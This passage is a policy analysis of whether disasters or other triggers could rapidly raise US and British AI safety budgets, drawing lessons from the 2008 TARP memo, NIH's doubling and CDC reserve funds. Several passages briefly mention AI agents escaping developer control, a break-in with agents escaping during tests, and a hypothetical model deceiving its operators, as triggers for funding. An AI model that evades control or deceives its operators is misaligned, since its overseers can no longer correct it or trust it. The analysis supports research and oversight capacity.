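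The list doesn't include the amount of harm. *AI risks are here* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports a similar point about regulation. Simon MacDougall of the software firm ZoomInfo told a conference that the biggest event isn't always the one that leads to new rules.

Fourteen rows are very weak evidence. Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no case. Six of the rows concern the same American health department. The list also comes from these same cases, so it was bound to fit them fairly well. The most serious problem is that nobody has counted the years in which all five conditions held and no budget jumped. AISI in 2026 met four of them and arguably the fifth, yet its increase probably fell short of a jump. The list is more useful for identifying which conditions are missing than for estimating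 the odds of a jump.

### Where the conditions stand now

The leaders, agencies and funding vehicles involved depend more on the country than on the event. Britain has a well-regarded institute, AISI, and a Treasury that can find money quickly, so almost any trigger would probably bring more money to AISI than to CAISI, its US counterpart.

In the United States, supplemental funding requests could carry a large increase for AI safety, but they are mostly made for other purposes. Edwards (2026), in *White House Submits $87.6B Supplemental Funding Request to Congress*, reports that the June request was for defence priorities, including $21 billion for munitions. Adding $90 million, enough to bring CAISI to $100 million a year, would have increased the request by about 0.1 per cent.

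CAISI may be gaining some allies. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus on 19 November. The caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members after a security incident. It can't appropriate money, but it could support an appropriator who is sympathetic to CAISI.

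Governments can reduce their dependence on industry by funding independent testing. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), one respondent complained that policymakers depended on industry and had "no independent capacity for evaluation". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also warned that a handful of companies held most of the expertise, and it named incident response as one of three capacities the government needed.

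Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts support at 66 per cent, up six points in under a year. In September, 86 per cent of Americans surveyed for the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Neither question mentioned a budget. The closest evidence of support for spending is in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, which reports that voters in political battlegrounds strongly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. Both would cost money, and the voters who favoured them may not want to pay for them.

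### Six possible triggers

The table shows which American budget would probably gain most from each trigger and which condition would be hardest for AI safety research to meet. Both columns are based on judgement.

| Trigger | Budget likely to gain most | Hardest condition for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly AI-aided cyberattack | Cyber defence | Agency, because a larger one already owns the problem |
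| AI-aided biological attack | Biosecurity | Remedy, because vaccines look more direct than model tests |
| Agents causing serious damage outside their developer's control | Research on controlling AI, if the cause is clear, otherwise cyber defence | Leader |
| A rival state's breakthrough | Defence and faster AI development | Remedy, because testing doesn't help a country catch up |
| Mass job losses | Benefits and retraining | Harm, because it is the wrong kind |
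| A change of government without a disaster | Cyber defence | Harm, because nothing makes the matter urgent |

Forecasters think a serious AI accident or attack is likely, though perhaps not soon. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, put the chance at 70 per cent, and the public put it at 35 per cent.

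The experts gave a 50 per cent chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035 and a 25 per cent chance by 2031. Multiplying these by 62 per cent gives overall chances of about 31 per cent by 2035 and 16 per cent by 2031, although medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The forecasters answered before the July break-in, and some would presumably give higher figures now.

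### Cyberattacks and biological attacks

In that survey, cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure were among the most likely sources of harm. But an attack has to be visible to move a budget. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a campaign that few people noticed, in which an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026.

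If an attack killed people, the obvious agency to receive more money would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. Trump had turned against the agency after its director vouched for the 2020 election, and it has lost nearly a third of its staff. But after the OpenAI incident in July, Republicans who had voted against its funding began trying to restore its money and staff, according to Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026). That incident, the best-known failure of control so far, therefore increased support for cyber defence before it brought CAISI any benefit.

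The cyber agency also starts from a far larger base. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that a House panel approved $2.7 billion in 2026 funding for it. That is 270 times CAISI's budget.

AI safety research would gain more if investigators showed that a commercial model's safeguards had failed, because people would then ask who had tested it. Supporters of the research would also need to reserve a share of the new money in advance. The extra $90 million that would bring CAISI's budget to $100 million is only about 3 per cent of the cyber agency's budget, but CAISI and the agency are funded through different spending bills. A supplemental appropriation could cover both.

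A biological attack would give biosecurity a similar advantage. The health agencies already publish a costed list of what they want, and companies lobby for it every year. The Institute for Security and Technology separately surveyed 25 experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 70 per cent expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons development within three years. That's a small group, and most forecasters in the other survey thought infrastructure failures and cyberattacks were more likely than deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

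If a company's records showed that its model had supplied a step the attackers could not have managed alone, the case for funding safety testing would be much stronger. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), conducted in May for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 81 per cent of Republican voters said the government should be able to delay a model if national security experts found that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. Those experts would need laboratories and staff to assess the threat.

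### Agents outside their developer's control

Damage by runaway agents is the only trigger on the list for which research on controlling AI is the most direct remedy. National security professionals no longer consider it far-fetched. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey conducted before the summer's incidents, a third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control.

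Even so, the first proposals after July were for new powers rather than new money. One bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Americans still worry more about people misusing AI than about agents acting alone, by 52 to 33 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll, so a politician taking up the cause would find it easier to campaign on the threat from criminals and terrorists.

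Safety research would benefit if its supporters presented it as a service with staff and a price. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reporting and a government able to investigate serious cases before the next one happens. If an investigation unit needed 200 specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, and $40 million of computing (all invented figures), it would cost $100 million a year, just enough to meet the working test. An appropriator can judge a request like that more easily than a request for "alignment research". But this framing would leave out some of the most important work, because nobody can promise what basic research on controlling AI will find.

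### A rival's breakthrough

A Chinese breakthrough would probably bring the largest increase in AI spending, with the smallest share going to safety. The government is already moving in that direction. In June, Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In July, the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, though it expected total federal research funding to fall (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

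*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a warning shot may not slow a race to deploy advanced AI. In its model, whoever deploys the most advanced AI first takes nearly everything, and a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the risk of disaster doesn't affect the decision to go first. In a simplified version with invented numbers, going first is worth 100 more than going second, and each side would lose 50 in a disaster, whoever leads. Each side still gains 100 by going first, and would even if the loss were 500.

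A warning shot can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose one side thinks the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if it leads and 20 per cent if its rival does. If the warning raises its estimate of the harm from 50 units to 500, the expected harm it avoids by leading rises from 5 units to 50. According to the model, a warning shot slows the race only if it leads to liability rules or other measures that change what the winner gains.

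Real governments have more choices than the model allows, and testing a system doesn't require giving up the race. Voters also seem less attached to winning than politicians assume. In a Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 per cent put speed first. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found a similar preference in February 2026 when its question mentioned that America could lose its lead.

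Safety research would gain most if the breakthrough came with a frightening defect. For example, a Chinese model that deceived its operators would give the Pentagon a reason to check its own models for the same behaviour. The military needs weapons that obey orders, and this argument could persuade legislators to fund the research even if they dislike the word "safety".

### Job losses

Mass unemployment would be highly visible and would provoke a strong political reaction. Eight in ten Americans already think the government should give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many want it to keep AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). But people who lose their jobs need income, which testing models for dangerous abilities won't provide. Spending on unemployment benefits would also rise automatically as people claimed them,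 leaving less room in the budget for everything else.

Job losses could still help safety research indirectly by leading to a new government department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a progressive plan for a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. If anger about job losses led to such a department, its first budget might include a testing division that Congress would not have funded separately. This is a remote possibility because the necessary law faces enormous opposition.

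### A change of government

Britain's taskforce shows that a willing leader can fund AI safety before any disaster. The United States now offers a partial test of how a change in political leadership affects this funding, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 while Trump keeps the presidency and the veto.

*What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) quotes the likely heads of the two homeland security committees, whose early plans are mostly about cyber defence. Maggie Hassan wants to reverse cuts to the cyber agency, and Bennie Thompson wants to hire staff there quickly and extend grants to states and cities. Hassan also mentions AI security risks, but neither committee controls CAISI's appropriation.

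CAISI has an unusual chance of a larger budget because of the timing of the 2027 spending bill. If Congress passes another stopgap in December that lasts until February or March, as Senator Rounds expects, the new majority will help write the final bill and could give CAISI more than the President requested. Democrats would need a reason to use their bargaining power on such a small centre, and there isn't an obvious one in the polls. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trust Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trust Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither.

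### Could the money come too late?

If a government waits for a disaster before spending more on AI safety, the money may come too late to help. An AI system capable of killing millions might do so the first time it fails badly. Even after a smaller failure, a government needs time to approve the money, hire people and get results. Respondents to the forecasting survey agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

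If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median expert estimates a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by then, and a 10 per cent chance by 2100. Most of the estimated risk this century therefore comes after 2030, which suggests that some useful time would remain. However, developers could make the decisive mistake years before it kills anyone.

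How far the objection applies depends on what the money buys. Governments can pay for monitoring, containment tests and incident teams within months if trained people exist. Basic research on why models misbehave takes years, and a sudden grant can't make up for lost time. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare argues that the government should use the alarm over Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic at first held back from release, to build this capacity now. Otherwise, it warns, when abilities next jump, officials may have to choose between a crackdown and living with the model.

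### Laws, lawsuits and company money

A government can also respond to an AI disaster without increasing its budget. On 12 June 2026 the United States used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which cost the government almost nothing. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a similar response. The median expert in the forecasting survey gives a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

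Legislation also faces resistance. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Experts consulted for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* had limited optimism about most of the 11 legal and policy options they were asked about. According to the paper, comprehensive federal action is unlikely soon, and more is likely to come from states and voluntary measures.

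The White House also prefers voluntary measures. Its order of 2 June set up a review of advanced models before release but ruled out any compulsory licence, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Companies can afford a great deal of safety work, but 74 per cent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the people who run them, and competition gives each company a reason to spend less than the public would like. MIT Sloan quotes Slattery, who co-wrote a 2025 study of AI experts, as saying that governments also have "limited incentives" to invest enough.

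This objection is right about what usually comes first, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect no public money at all, because most of the proposed laws need testers or investigators. Officials can't make much use of a power to delay dangerous models if they can't tell which ones are dangerous. Legislators could charge developers fees to pay for testing and investigation, as air travellers help pay for airport screening. An institute with income from fees would depend less on the next disaster for its funding.

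## Can anyone prepare for a sudden increase?

Supporters of AI safety spending can't control when an incident happens, when a sympathetic president takes office or when a suitable bill is moving through Congress. Some would write plans now and wait, because officials in a crisis tend to use plans that already exist. Others would try to raise the ordinary budget a little every year, because money granted in a crisis often disappears. Sceptics doubt that either approach is worth much, because nobody knows which event will bring the money or what governments will want to spend it on.

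### The Treasury's "break the glass" memo

The best evidence for writing plans in advance comes from the 2008 financial crisis. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March, two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo on what to do if the whole banking system ran short of capital. Swagel (2009) recalls that they went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April and discussed them with Federal Reserve staff. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took both men to present the plan to Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke in April.

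The memo set out four options. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks themselves, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. Swagel and Kashkari envisioned a $500 billion fund, but they saw no chance that Congress would agree to it. The economy was still growing, and Paulson could ask for that much only by announcing that the financial system was about to collapse, when it might be too late.

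In September the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and a day later the Fed had to rescue the insurer AIG. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion. The House voted the plan down on 29 September, and share prices fell by almost 9 per cent that day. An amended bill became law on 3 October. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, credit the fall in share prices with reducing some of the resistance to the plan.

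Paulson had asked for the money to buy bad assets and, by Swagel's account, intended to do so. But markets kept falling, and he decided that buying stakes in banks would do more good per dollar. Officials finished the terms in four days, and on 13 October the heads of the nine largest banks came to the Treasury and accepted them. By late October a separate team had nearly finished preparing auctions for the bad assets, but Paulson cancelled them. By late January the Treasury had put $194.2 billion into 317 institutions.

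So the government dropped the option it had asked Congress to fund and used another from the same memo, which it could do because the law was broad enough to allow both. Swagel thinks an open request to buy stakes in banks would have won no Republican votes in the House.

Swagel helped write the memo, so he has some reason to think well of it. The government got the money because of the collapse, and most of it bought investments that the Treasury could later sell, so it isn't comparable to a yearly budget. By September, officials had already argued through the memo's options with the Fed. They wrote the final terms in four days, so perhaps they could have written the options in a week, but they had no week to spare. Like the Hart-Rudman Commission's design for homeland security, the memo probably influenced how the government used its new powers more than whether it got them.

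### Doubling a budget without a disaster

People who prefer steady growth can point to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998, under President Clinton, to $27 billion in 2003, under President Bush. Hollon's *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum* reports that Congress had reached the halfway point of the doubling by December 2000, so the anthrax letters of 2001 can't have caused it.

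The budget then stopped growing. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 article by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the results. NIH spending fell by 6.6 per cent in real terms between 2004 and 2007. From 2003 to 2006 the agency protected the value of each grant by making 20 per cent fewer new awards, while applications kept rising. Scientists who had trained during the boom suffered most, because they were seeking their first grants just as grants became scarce. Universities had also borrowed and built, expecting growth to continue. *NIH in the Budget Doldrums*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes record spending on campus construction.

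A freeze alone can do this much damage because most of a research budget pays for grants awarded in earlier years. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and awards four-year grants, so that $25 million becomes available for new ones each year. Its budget then rises by $20 million a year for five years. In each of the first four years, it has $45 million for new grants. In the fifth it has $65 million, because the $45 million of grants from the first year have ended and the budget has risen by another $20 million. If the budget then freezes at $200 million, only $45 million is available for new grants in the sixth year, a fall of 31 per cent.

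Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that research budgets should grow gradually and that universities should set aside part of each grant to support researchers when growth slows. They found no sign that the doubling produced a dramatic burst of good research.

The NIH case shows that a budget can grow a great deal without a disaster, but it is less encouraging for a small programme. NIH's budget grew by about 14 per cent a year, and at that rate CAISI's $10 million would take more than 17 years to reach $100 million. NIH also had universities and patients' groups across the country to argue for it every year.

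### If nobody can predict the moment

The sceptics are right about timing. Even the Treasury officials who wrote the 2008 memo thought a few weeks later that things were improving. Their analysis in February had suggested that unemployment might reach 6.5 per cent or more by the end of the year if financial problems proved worse than expected, and it reached 7.2 per cent.

A plan can be worth having even if nobody knows when it will be needed, provided it is cheap enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that five planners cost $1.75 million a year, that there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a sudden $500 million, and that a good plan would make that money 10 per cent more useful. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $5 million a year, well above the planners' cost. If the chance is only one in fifty, the benefit falls to $1 million, which is less than the planners cost.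 Sceptics of planning therefore can't rely on unpredictability alone. They have to argue that large increases are very rare, or that plans hardly improve how the money is used.

### Tools to prepare in advance

Draft legislation is probably the cheapest tool, since it requires mainly the time of lawyers and congressional staff. But a bad draft can cause delays. Paulson's three-page draft included a clause that would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions, and the uproar over it helped produce a law with several layers of oversight. Swagel calls the draft's brevity a communications mistake.

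Recent AI bills have mostly offered government new powers. The July bill on shutting down risky models would give the Department of Homeland Security one such power, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In late November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three shutdown proposals in California and Congress, none of them law, and criticised them for leaving the triggers undefined. A testing centre would benefit more from a draft bill that funded the people who would judge whether a model had met a shutdown trigger.

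Authorising a programme before funding it takes more political effort, as the stalled bill to write CAISI into law shows, but it lets Congress add money later without first designing an office. An authorised programme can still go unfunded for years, or get authority it can't use. In July 2008 Congress created Hope for Homeowners, with $300 billion of authority to help people refinance their mortgages. Lenders didn't want to reduce what borrowers owed, and by mid-2009 the programme had refinanced few loans.

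A reserve fund goes further, because the money is already there. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compares two such funds. Congress created one of them, the Public Health Emergency Fund, in 1983 for any kind of health emergency. Congress last added money in 1993, the same year the health department last used the fund, for an outbreak of hantavirus. In June 2023 the balance was about $57,000.

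The other fund belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. Congress created it in 2018 for infectious diseases only and put in $50 million for 2019 and $85 million for 2020. On 22 January 2020, a month before the administration first asked Congress for emergency money, the health secretary allowed the CDC to use the fund for Covid-19. The CDC spent it on airport screening, quarantine and laboratory supplies. By the end of fiscal 2020 the agency had committed $104.4 million, nearly all the regular budget money that remained in the fund after a $30 million transfer elsewhere.

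Congress added $600 million to the CDC fund after the pandemic began, and most of that was still unspent in May 2023. A large balance can attract people who want to use it for something else, as Congress did with Project BioShield's reserve. But when Congress took back unspent pandemic money in 2023, it preserved the transfers to the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Officials told GAO that an emergency request can take two to three months to prepare and clear before it reaches Congress. An AI reserve of perhaps $20 million could pay for investigators and computing during that time. The main drawback is that the money sits idle, which is hard to defend to a subcommittee that is cutting other programmes.

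Standing contracts also save time, by settling prices and terms before anyone needs the work. Operation Warp Speed benefited from earlier vaccine contracts, but a standby contract can fail, as it did at the Baltimore factory. Signing a contract during a crisis is risky too. Swagel complains that the outside firm hired for the Treasury's auctions did not seem to understand why the design of the auctions mattered. For AI, governments could use standing contracts with cloud companies and independent testers, and agreements that give officials access to a model within hours of an incident. CAISI's present agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company in trouble might refuse access.

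Lists of projects ready to fund are also fairly cheap to put together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, runs *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals to prepare for advanced AI. People send in a pitch of 200 to 400 words, and IFP helps turn the best pitches into project plans, finds philanthropic funders and looks for someone to lead each project. Authors receive $10,000 for a published proposal. AI changes so quickly that a list could be out of date within a year, and any list reflects the interests of whoever chose the projects. A government would still have to run a fair competition before paying for most of the projects.

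### The capacity to spend well

Money can arrive faster than an organisation can use it. Researchers who understand the newest models are the hardest people to find, because AI companies pay far more than the government does. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve of technical staff. Members of the reserve could also get security clearances, which often take months, before an emergency.

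For computing power, security is a bigger problem than quantity. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites other researchers who suggest that a testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in one company's cluster. But some tests require a copy of the model itself, which a foreign government would want to steal. The proposal therefore calls for a facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attacks by other states. Construction would not begin until the second year.

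Outside research groups can take some of the money, but they also need time to grow. A sudden rise in grants may only raise salaries or move the same few people between institutions. Many people are interested in the field. A single policy fellowship drew 3,700 applicants (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026), although many of them would need training before they could test a model.

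Suppose Congress reacted to a disaster by raising a testing centre's budget from $10 million to $500 million for one year. IFP's published cost model for CAISI is based on an assumed cost of about $350,000 per post, including salary, benefits and running costs. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads, then 18 per cent of that total for outside contracts and computing. The full cost of one post is therefore $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000. At that price, the centre's budget would go from supporting 22 people to supporting 1,100.

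A centre of 22 people could not hire more than a thousand in a year. The table is based on 80 hires spread evenly through the year, which is already optimistic, and on the centre being able to commit the whole setup cost in the first year.

| Use of the money | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, with their contracts and computing | $28 million | 22 existing posts and an average of 40 new ones |
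| Secure computing and other setup costs | $275 million | Top of the Federation of American Scientists' range |
| Research grants | $100 million | About 33 grants of $1 million a year for three years |
| Left over | $97 million | |

If the centre had to return the unspent $97 million, its managers would be tempted to sign large contracts before the year ended. The firms best able to take such contracts would include the AI companies whose models the centre tests.

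The second year could be worse. If the budget fell to $50 million, the centre could afford 110 posts. That would cover the 102 people in the example, but a centre that had managed to grow to 300 would have to dismiss almost two-thirds of its staff. The most recent recruits would probably suffer first, as the NIH's young scientists did.

The same $500 million would achieve much more if the law let the centre spend it over five years. At the low end of the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, its recommended centre would cost $155 million to set up and $67 million a year to run, for a total of $490 million over five years. The time limit the law sets on spending could therefore matter as much as a large change in the amount.

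### Proposals for an AI emergency

Governments and think tanks have begun to plan for AI emergencies, though few of the plans include a cost estimate. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI work with industry to prepare incident response teams for AI, including portable equipment kits. It also encouraged the federal cyber agency to update its instructions for handling incidents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CNAS (2025) called the plan an ambitious foundation but found that it did not settle who had the authority to do what.

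The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, notes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but argues that the United States still has no federal plan for what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold. China has gone further, at least on paper. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines define levels of severity and a four-phase response. The Strategist, which reports this, argues that Australia should do the same.

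Two American proposals do include costs. The Federation of American Scientists proposes turning CAISI into a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. Its director would advise the President on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior security officials. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its present duties and $84 million for all of them. These estimates partly address Jay Obernolte's complaint that nobody knew how much the centre needed, although both come from organisations that want it to grow. The $84 million version would be more than eight times CAISI's appropriation but still less than the $100 million in the working test.

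The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the White House science office and the National Science Foundation make AI security and assurance (methods for checking that a system is reliable) national research priorities. That would give grant-making agencies an agenda to follow if money arrived suddenly.

The administration could also act before Congress does. According to IFP, NIST's leaders could redirect about 70 per cent of the agency's main research account, which holds roughly $1.1 billion. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses that usually provides tens of millions of dollars a year. Using either for CAISI would take money from something else, but officials who wanted a larger centre would not have to wait for a disaster or a new law.

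### Preparing for the wrong crisis

A plan may fit the last emergency better than the next one. Congress set up the CDC fund after Ebola and Zika, but health officials told GAO they still lacked a similar source of money for other threats. An AI plan written after the Hugging Face break-in might likewise focus on agents that escape during tests and be of little help if a model gave someone the missing step for a biological weapon.

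Of the two funds, Congress left only the health department's broad one empty. Two cases are too few to show that breadth was the reason, but legislators may find it easier to fund protection against a named danger than a broad plan. A request may work better if it names the danger but buys things that are useful in many emergencies, such as testers with clearances and secure computers. The 2008 memo also suggests offering several options in case the first choice fails.

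A more troubling objection is that a crisis favors whoever has a plan, even a bad one. Legislators with a few days to act can't compare ten proposals carefully. In 2008 many academic economists attacked the plan to buy bad assets, and some argued for putting capital directly into banks, which the Treasury ended up doing. An open debate in April might have improved the plan, but it might also have started the bank run that officials feared.

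AI safety plans seldom need that kind of secrecy. Planners can publish the costs and let opponents look for mistakes before anyone is in a hurry. They can also set a time limit. The Federation of American Scientists suggests authorising its proposed centre for five years, with an independent review after three. AI companies and defence contractors will have their own plans, so refusing to write one wouldn't keep bad plans out.

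Waiting for a disaster is a poor strategy, because a plan that works only afterwards can limit the damage but can't prevent the disaster. The Treasury had its options in April 2008, but it couldn't get the money until the financial system was already failing, and unemployment rose from 4.9 per cent in January to 7.2 per cent in December. Swagel suspects that the warnings of collapse Paulson and Bernanke used to persuade Congress also frightened households and businesses into spending less.

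That is a reason to start with preparations that would be useful even without a sudden increase. A centre with $26 million a year and experienced managers could test more models now and absorb a sudden increase much better than a centre with $10 million. Appointing a permanent director for CAISI would be one of the cheapest preparations, and the administration could do it without waiting for Congress.
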